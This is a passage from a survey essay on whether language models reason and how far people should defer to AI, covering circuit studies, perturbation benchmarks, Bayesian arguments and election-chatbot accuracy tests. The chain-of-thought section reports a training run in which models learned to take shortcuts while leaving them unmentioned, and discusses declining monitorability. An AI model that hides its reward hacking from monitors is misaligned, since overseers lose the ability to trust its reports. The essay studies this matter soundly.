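Also in 2025, Kim and colleagues looked for a logical circuit in models trained on ordinary text. They gave a model the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and recorded the activity of each component. They ran another prompt in which the second premise was "All Q are C", so nothing follows about A and C. While the model processed this prompt, they replaced the activity of one component with its recording from the first. If the prediction changed a lot, the component was probably part of the circuit.

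Researchers found a circuit in language models that works on syllogisms regardless of their content. But other parts of the model, which store knowledge about the world, could override it when a valid conclusion was hard to believe. Chan and colleagues note that the study covered only base models, so it may not show how a chatbot handles the same arguments.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over lines of their opponent's discs. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

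Millière and Buckner describe how researchers used simple probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. The researchers then changed that activity so that it represented a disc as having the other colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, although no game in its input had led to that position. A system that only repeated common sequences of moves would have had no representation of the board to use.

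Later work made the result less impressive. Othello-GPT seems to use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent algorithm for the whole board. It combines the results of these rules into a prediction that is usually right. A person who has learned the game applies one rule about turning over discs to every line on the board. A local rule that covers only a few squares is much more like the dispositions Shea calls content-specific.

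So a network can represent a small world and use that representation without having a general rule for how the world works. There is also no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out several possible moves in advance, which is unsurprising because it was trained to predict legal moves, not to win.

### Changed sums and taller towers

Researchers who can't examine a model's internals can still change the problems they give it and check whether it still answers correctly. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in a study called GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular test into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. They tested more than 20 models, and average scores fell by between 0.3 and 9.2 percentage points. The smallest fall was GPT-4o's, from 95.2% on the original test to 94.9%.

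A second change lowered scores far more, by between 17.5 and 65.7 points. The researchers added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

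Desi Ivanova and two colleagues replied that scores should be expected to vary somewhat between versions of a test. A model that gets 90% of such problems right will, by chance, score between 84 and 96 on most sets of 100. Such variation weakens the evidence from changed names and numbers, but it can't explain a fall of 65 points. The results with the irrelevant remark show that many models of 2024 were easy to mislead. It is less clear that the models weren't reasoning, because schoolchildren also learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason, and some would subtract the five.

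In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, tested models that write a long chain of thought. They used puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. On puzzles of medium size, these models did better than models without a chain of thought. Beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. As the chain-of-thought models approached that size, they wrote less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not help.

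Small errors could produce much of the collapse, even though it looks like the end of an ability. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time. It would solve the puzzle with 5 disks about 97% of the time and with 10 disks about 36% of the time. With 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it would almost never succeed, and neither would a careful person working with a pencil.

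Alex Lawsen raised other problems in a reply that named the model Claude Opus as its first author. Some solutions were too long for the models to write out in full, but when Lawsen asked instead for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, models could write it. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to carry a group across, had no solution, and the researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

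These objections don't explain one result. A model that could solve a 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, failed a river crossing puzzle that takes only 11. If the model made errors at a constant rate per move, it would fail less often on the shorter puzzle. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common online, while those to larger river crossings are rare, so the model's success probably depended on how familiar the puzzle was.

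All these scores are now out of date. In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Novaknown reports that six checkers accept the proof. This shows that the leading models can now produce long chains of exact steps, at least when a checker can reject the bad ones. Claude can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one before. The Olympiad problems on which Gemini reached gold-medal standard in 2025 were also new. Millière and Buckner still warn that models which solve advanced mathematics can fail variations on trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. But the study they cite for this is from 2023, so it is poor evidence about today's models.

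Familiarity affects people too. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, but most people choose the A and the 4. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, and the cards show drinks and ages. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models, like people, are more accurate when the content of a problem fits its logic. The models were also less confident on the problems that people take longer to solve.

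So sensitivity to content isn't enough to show that a system doesn't reason. The system may be sensitive to content because it uses both general rules and particular associations, as Shea thinks humans do.

### Is the chain of thought the model's reason?

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that a chain of thought stores what a model needs to continue, rather than recording how it reached its answer. Such a record would let readers check the model's reasoning as they check a colleague's. They ask us to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while our memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval we can read the board and add one word. We would write what we needed to continue, perhaps in abbreviations nobody else would understand, and leave out most of the work we did in our heads.

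A language model is in much the same position. Write S₀ for the user's input and M for one run of the network. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ adds the new token to the end of the text. Nothing passes from one run to the next except the text. (Engineers do store some of the network's internal numbers to save time, but the network could always recompute them from the text.) The chain of thought is therefore the state of a computation, like the numbers in a calculator's memory.

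Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones. For example, 14 is 1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1. A program that writes the sequence needs every earlier number to compute the next, but its output, "1, 1, 2, 5, 14", doesn't show the multiplications. Another program might add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write "11, 11, 12, 15, 24" and compute the sequence just as well, but it would mislead anyone who read the numbers literally.

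These examples show that a text can drive a computation without explaining it. Levy and colleagues cite evidence that some real models' chains are like this. Models sometimes fail to use details of what they have written, and researchers have trained models to write irrelevant chains and still answer correctly.

One can also test a particular step by changing it. If someone replaces the 5 in the Catalan sequence with a 6, a program that uses the number normally will next write 16 instead of 14. If it still writes 14, it did not use the 5. The test is harder to run on a capable model, which may detect the change and correct it. But when changing a step changes the answer as the step's meaning would lead us to expect, that step was one of the model's reasons, at least in the sense that its content helped cause the answer.

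How well the text matches the computation also depends on training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. The run was not part of any released model. Over the run, words to do with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same.

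This counts against reading a chain of thought as a complete account of what the model did, but also against Levy and colleagues' advice to stop reading it as English. Before the pressure took effect, the text mentioned almost nine out of ten shortcuts, so anyone reading it as ordinary prose would have learned a good deal about what the model was doing.

Models may also come to rely less on a written chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without one when their base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes in architecture also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. draganover's *Hillclimbing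 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity.

Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so better models will probably do more of their work before they write anything. OpenAI also found that some later training can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought show. Both measures are imperfect guides to how much a reader can learn from the text, but they suggest that readers will be able to learn less from it in future.

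Language models are less different from people in this respect than they may seem. Peters pointed out that scientists can sincerely give reasons for a conclusion they reached in some other way, and we don't infer that scientists never reason. When a chain of thought is unfaithful, readers can't use it to check the answer, but the computation that produced the answer may still have been reasoning.

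### Which accounts current models satisfy

Millière and Buckner conclude that whether language models reason depends on what reasoning is taken to be. They find the case that models reason tenuous if reasoning requires beliefs and endorsement. But if it requires only the right sort of transition between structured representations, they think the evidence increasingly suggests that models can reason "in principle, if not in practice".

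The least demanding account Millière and Buckner discuss is one Buckner developed with animals in mind, and it doesn't require sentences or logic. An animal that treats a new fruit as edible because it resembles fruits that were good to eat may be making an inference. A language model would qualify if it used general procedures that respond to structure, and not only memorised pairs of inputs and outputs, to produce its steps. Wu's small network qualifies. For the leading models the evidence is indirect, but it is hard to see how memorised pairs could yield proofs of previously unproved theorems. Millière and Buckner's article went to press before most of those proofs existed, and its qualification "if not in practice" now looks too cautious for this account.

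Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare inferential transitions require more, namely representations with sentence-like parts and a logical rule that works on them. There is some evidence that language models have suitable parts. Researchers have found that models given a text about several people and their attributes attach matching internal tags to each person and that person's attribute. Whether this amounts to anything like a sentence is disputed.

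The syllogism circuit is a candidate for the logical rule, even though other knowledge can override it. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the mind applies its rules other things being equal, and people who reject a valid argument because they dislike its conclusion still have the rule. A more serious doubt is that the circuit may follow a shortcut that merely happens to agree with a logical rule on the arguments researchers tried, like the procedure that concluded that all dogs are cats. Testing the circuit on many invalid arguments would help settle this.

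Wright's proposal requires the model to accept its premises, so the model must have something like beliefs. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. It should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, show up in the same way across subjects, and guide the model's outputs. They found existing methods fall short. Probes seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but they did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently picked up something else, such as whether a sentence looks like one from an encyclopedia.

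Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can tell that chatbots have beliefs without looking inside them. They argue that people usually mean it literally when they say that chatbots answer questions, and that nothing can answer a question without beliefs and intentions. But people also say that the satnav thinks they are on the motorway, and this is a poor reason to credit it with a mind. The failure of the probes doesn't show that models lack beliefs either, since the probes may be bad. So whether current models reason in Wright's sense remains open.

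Boghossian's taking condition is the hardest to meet. A model can write that its premises support its conclusion, but those words may not have helped produce the conclusion. Even if they did, Boghossian would still ask whether the model is responsible for drawing the conclusion, which no experiment on circuits could show.

Millière and Buckner suspect that some of the disagreement arises because people are trying to explain different things under the same name. That seems right about the word "reasoning", but not about which computations a model performs. If a model calls 8,191 prime only because that number appears in lists of primes, we have very little reason to trust its answer about a number on no list, but if it runs trial division, we can trust that answer as much as its answer about 8,191.

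## From 2022: how far to defer to AI, and how far people do

Chatbot users can seldom tell whether a model worked out its answer or took it from a list, but they still have to decide how much to rely on it. Millions of people began facing this decision after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues give an early example in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. In March 2023, one of them asked Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa. Google Search correctly answered 1503, while ChatGPT answered 1802. Heersmink and colleagues argue that users struggle to match their trust to a chatbot's trustworthiness because they can't see how it works and the conversation flows so easily.

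A person defers to a chatbot when they believe an answer because the chatbot gave it. Philosophers were already debating how far people should defer to human experts, and some have since applied ideas from that debate to AI.

### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) summarises a strict rule she had defended in a book two years earlier. If you conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than you to get the truth about some question, the fact that they believe an answer is a reason for you to believe it too, and it replaces your own reasons instead of adding to them. Zagzebski calls this the preemption thesis and models it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

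The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose you answer 70% of questions of some kind correctly and an expert answers 95% correctly. If you always adopt the expert's view, you will also be right 95% of the time. If you sometimes overrule the expert, you will do worse, unless you can tell when the expert is wrong.

Zagzebski states the thesis in terms of what an authority believes, but according to a review of her earlier book, *Epistemic Authority*, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense.

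Critics object that the rule makes people give up good reasons. Suppose you have shown by trial division that 8,191 is prime, and a number theorist then tells you so. Under preemption, you should stop basing your belief on the divisions and base it on the number theorist's word. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger argues that preemption has problematic results when you and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. In *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?* (2017), Dormandy adds that a belief loses its justification if you have reasons for it but don't use them. On her view, you can base your belief on both the divisions and the number theorist's word.

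Others take a middle position. Jennifer Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that people should neither always replace their reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower form of preemption that allows a layperson to rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

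### Lange on deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether preemption is the right rule for deferring to AI. He calls a system an artificial epistemic authority if it is reliable and in a better position than its user to know about some subject. The case for preemption is in some ways stronger for AI than for people, since a system that reads X-rays doesn't get tired and can improve much faster than a radiologist. But Lange thinks three standard objections to preemption are also stronger for AI.

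The first is that an authority may not have used everything the user knows. A doctor may have noticed a rash that nobody entered into a diagnostic system. If she is impressed by the system's track record, she may assume that its output already reflects the rash.

Another objection is that preemption can trap people in communities with bad authorities. Followers of a human authority may notice the authority's hesitations or contradictions. Lange thinks AI systems show few such signs and may also select much of what their users read.

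Finally, a user who preempts gives up her own reasons and may get none in return. A doctor can usually work out roughly how a colleague reached a diagnosis, but she can't do this with an opaque system.

The last two objections apply more to an image classifier than to a chatbot, which gives reasons when asked and often hedges. But the reasons may have had nothing to do with how the model produced its answer, so they help less than they seem to.

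Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which users should weigh an AI's verdict together with their other evidence. In practice, he recommends that they defer to an artificial authority unless:

- the question lies outside the subject on which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a person or another system of comparable reliability disagrees;
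- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing. If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and her ordinary reasons make no difference. The fourth condition is hard to apply to an opaque system, because the user has to guess which factors went into its output. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify as authorities. He thinks medical-imaging systems come close if they have a narrow task and have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

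### The difference in numbers

Suppose a user gives a claim a probability of 0.30. A system that is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, affirms it. To weigh this answer with her own evidence, she can imagine 1,000 claims to which she would give the same probability, 300 of them true. The system affirms 285 of the true claims and 35 of the 700 false ones. So the probability that a claim it affirms is true is

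285 / (285 + 35) ≈ 0.89

If she follows the rule of preemption, she drops her 0.30. She takes even odds as the base rate, so out of 1,000 claims, 500 are true and 500 are false. The system affirms 475 of the true claims and 25 of the false ones, so 475 of the 500 claims it affirms are true, or 0.95.

The right number depends on how reliable her 0.30 is. If about 30% of the claims to which she gives that probability are true, she should end up at 0.89. If her 0.30 is a hunch with no connection to the truth, and half of such claims are true, she should end up at 0.95. Weighing the evidence properly also leads to 0.95 in the second case, because it gives such a hunch no weight. Preemption therefore gives the same result as weighing when the user's own reasons add nothing to the system's verdict.

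In this example, the user believes the claim under either rule. The rules lead to opposite beliefs only when a claim is initially very improbable. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of 0.02, and 20 in 1,000 such claims are true. The system's "yes" then raises the probability only to about 0.28. If she deferred on all 1,000 claims, she would make 50 mistakes, because the system answers "no" to one true claim and "yes" to 49 false ones. If she ignored the system and rejected every claim, she would make only 20. So even someone who is less accurate than the system overall can sometimes tell when she should overrule it.

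These calculations assume that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the user's, but both may have learned from the same faulty website. Suppose the user's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, which is why evidence against a claim leaves her with a 0.30 probability that it is true. The table covers 1,000 claims, half of them true. In the last column, the system makes mistakes only on claims where the user's evidence is also misleading.

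| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 665 | 700 |
| Only the system is right | 285 | 250 |
| Only the user is right | 35 | 0 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 50 |
| Chance that the system is right when they disagree | 89% | 100% |
| Chance that the system is right when they agree | 98% | 93% |

If they share errors in this way, the user should move from 0.30 to 1 when the system says "yes", because the system is never wrong when they disagree. When they agree, she should be slightly less confident than the system's 95% record suggests, since all its mistakes fall among those cases. A user who preempts stays at 95% throughout, which is right on average but doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

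Shared errors are also harder to catch. If the user checks the system only when she disagrees with it, she finds 35 of its 50 mistakes when its errors are unrelated to hers and none when they are shared.

### Can people tell when an answer is wrong?

*Caveat Usor* proposes that people can stop questioning an AI system, as Nguyen's climber stops questioning her rope, as long as they would start again if they saw signs that it was unreliable. They don't have to look for such signs. This policy is sensible only if people can recognise the signs.

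In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, 25 for each of five conditions, and showed each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether one was right. The exam was too hard for most of them to work out the answers themselves.

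| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

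Palod and colleagues call the last column false trust. In their figures, it was highest among people who saw no explanation, which contradicts their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increase it. They attribute that group's false trust to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had limited knowledge too.

People who saw the one-sided argument accepted slightly more wrong answers, 58% instead of 54%, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance. The seven-point fall among people who saw arguments on both sides, the kind of explanation Palod and colleagues regard as most promising, could easily be chance too.

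Seeing a chain of thought made people accept 15 percentage points more of the AI's right answers and no more of its wrong ones. If all the judgements were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in about one in 40 such experiments. But each person made eight judgements, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

Participants' sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. When they rated a chain of thought as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but 56% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

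None of the explanations gave these people good grounds for belief, since at least two in five of the answers they accepted were wrong. But the experiment doesn't show how often people form false beliefs in ordinary use, because half the answers were wrong by design. If people who see a chain of thought behaved the same way with a system that is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers they would reject 23 of the 50 wrong ones, but also about 238 right ones. A defender of preemption would point out that they would do better to accept every answer.

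### Why people defer

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, think that a visible chain of thought can encourage people to defer too much. They argue from other people's research and ran no experiment. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like something that thinks, which in their view makes it possible for people to defer to it but doesn't by itself make them do so. All people can think, for example, but we don't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. Users also have to regard the system as more capable than themselves, and Lack and colleagues say that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference.

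Lack and colleagues cite some worrying medical studies. In one, an AI's explanation conflicted with known medical facts, and some participants remarked that "the model must know something I don't". In a study of skin diagnosis, explanations made laypeople more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for their reasons. Palod's experiment doesn't support going that far, since participants who saw a chain of thought judged 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 54% for those who saw only the answer.

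People might also turn to AI because they distrust other people, which Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) call deferred trust. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, they asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whom they would consult in 30 imagined situations. The students chose an adult 35% of the time, an AI chatbot 28%, a peer 25%, and a priest or voice assistant the rest of the time. Those who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults tended to choose AI more often.

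Their evidence for this is weak. They trained a statistical model to predict who would choose AI in three of the situations, using students' trust in people, age, technology use and other characteristics. It scored between 0.54 and 0.63, where random guessing would score 0.5. Wu and Zhang's face-sorting network scored 0.954 on the same measure. The researchers also didn't change how much anyone trusted people, so they can't show that distrust caused the choices. Liking chatbots may instead have led students to think less of human advice.

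Even if distrust does move people towards AI, it doesn't justify believing what the AI tells them. Finding out that your uncle is often wrong about history isn't evidence that a chatbot is right. It could still be reasonable to prefer the chatbot for some questions, and the students' preferences did vary by subject. They chose AI 74% of the time in a group of nine situations that included historical questions and recipes, but preferred people for social and moral situations.

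### Seven chatbots and one election

Choosing AI for factual questions works only if the AI is reliable about those facts. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI products tested on voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises her report, 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

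A voter can't infer much about her own chatbot from the 13.9% figure, because the rate varied widely between products. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. The other four averaged about 7%, assuming each product answered the same number of questions.

These differences should greatly affect what she believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that she can still register, and her chatbot tells her she can. Assume that it is equally likely to be wrong whether or not she can register. If it has the average record, its answer should raise her estimate to about 73%. With ChatGPT's record, her estimate should rise to 79%, and with Claude's, to only 46%.

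Even her own chatbot's record may not apply to the version she uses. Anthropic told McQue that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the ordinary website. Records can also go out of date. While States United was collecting answers from Google's AI for *AI and Elections*, Google replaced many of its written summaries with lists of links, so the earlier results no longer described what users saw.

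Other tests add to the confusion because they count different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. All these figures may be correct, but a voter can't easily tell which applies to her question, which is an everyday form of the generality problem for reliabilism.

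She doesn't have to solve it, because she can look up the deadline on her state's election website in a minute or two. Chatbots can also leave voters better informed than older sources do. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures, against a traditional voter guide. People who used BallotBot were 18% more accurate on questions that required reading further into the guide, and answered them 10% faster. Such test results are better evidence than users' opinions of a chatbot. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas in which people rated an AI voter guide as accurate and trustworthy, but their ratings don't show that it was.

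### When everyone relies on the same systems

Deferring to a reliable system may be sensible for each person and still do harm if everyone does it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People have reflective knowledge only if they understand why something is true or, failing that, keep evaluating how reliable their source is.
2. Language models reliably pass on what people have already established, but can't themselves justify it in this reflective way.
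3. The more reliable the models are, the less reason people have to understand things for themselves.
4. So as people rely on them more, society will produce less reflective knowledge, and people will become worse at their jobs and at their duties as citizens.

The second premise is out of date. Novaknown reports that six checkers accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved before. But this hardly removes Hila's worry, because nobody yet understands the proof.

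The third premise would apply to any reliable source, and, as Hardwig argued, people have always depended on experts. But when a patient relies on her doctor, the doctor still has the relevant knowledge. If the doctor also relies on a system, there may be nobody left who can tell when the system is wrong. Lange thinks specialists can avoid losing their skills by weighing the system's outputs alongside their own reasons. This may be too hopeful, because a doctor who sees the system's diagnosis first may never form her own reasons. A hospital could ask her to record her own diagnosis before seeing the system's.

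Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few people mind that accountants are out of practice at long division, because accountants can check one calculator against another. The loss matters more when human judgement is the only check.

People who rely on the same system also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 voters each ask a different neighbour about a deadline, and 5% of the neighbours are wrong. About 50 voters get a wrong date. If they all ask one chatbot that is wrong about 5% of deadlines, usually none gets a wrong date, but occasionally all 1,000 do. The average number of voters misled is the same, but 1,000 people missing a deadline in one district could change who wins. Second opinions also become less useful. If three advisers are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. If all three repeat what the same system tells them, they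 will be wrong together 5% of the time.

On the other hand, a company can correct a chatbot's mistake for everyone at once, which nobody can do for 50 neighbours. But somebody has to notice the mistake first. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked on a link to check it. That might be enough when many people see the same answer. If 10,000 people read the same wrong date and 0.5% check it, 50 people can report it. If the chatbot writes a different answer for each user, most mistakes have only one reader, and at that rate 199 out of 200 will go unnoticed.

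In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and Google Research expect answers to become more personal and AI agents to do research, report news and teach with little human input. They warn that people may lose cognitive skills and that shared knowledge may drift from human standards. But they also think an agent that adapts to each learner could help many more people understand difficult subjects. Their last point is a good reply to Hila, since a student can ask the same model to do her proof or to explain it until she understands.

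One proposal is that people should trust AI agents only if the agents are demonstrably competent, make claims that others can test, and show the intellectual virtues we look for in people. The proposal also includes technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience.

The voting test suggests that competence would have to be measured separately for each subject and each version of a system. Records of sources would help with shared errors by showing users when two chatbots agree only because they drew on the same website. Few users may check these records, but a program could compare the sources for them.

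Some independent human judgement can be worth protecting even if people are less accurate than the machines. In the numerical example, the user is right 70% of the time and the system 95%. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, she can catch 35 of its 50 mistakes by checking the answers she disagrees with. If she learned what she knows from the system, she may share its mistakes and catch none of them.
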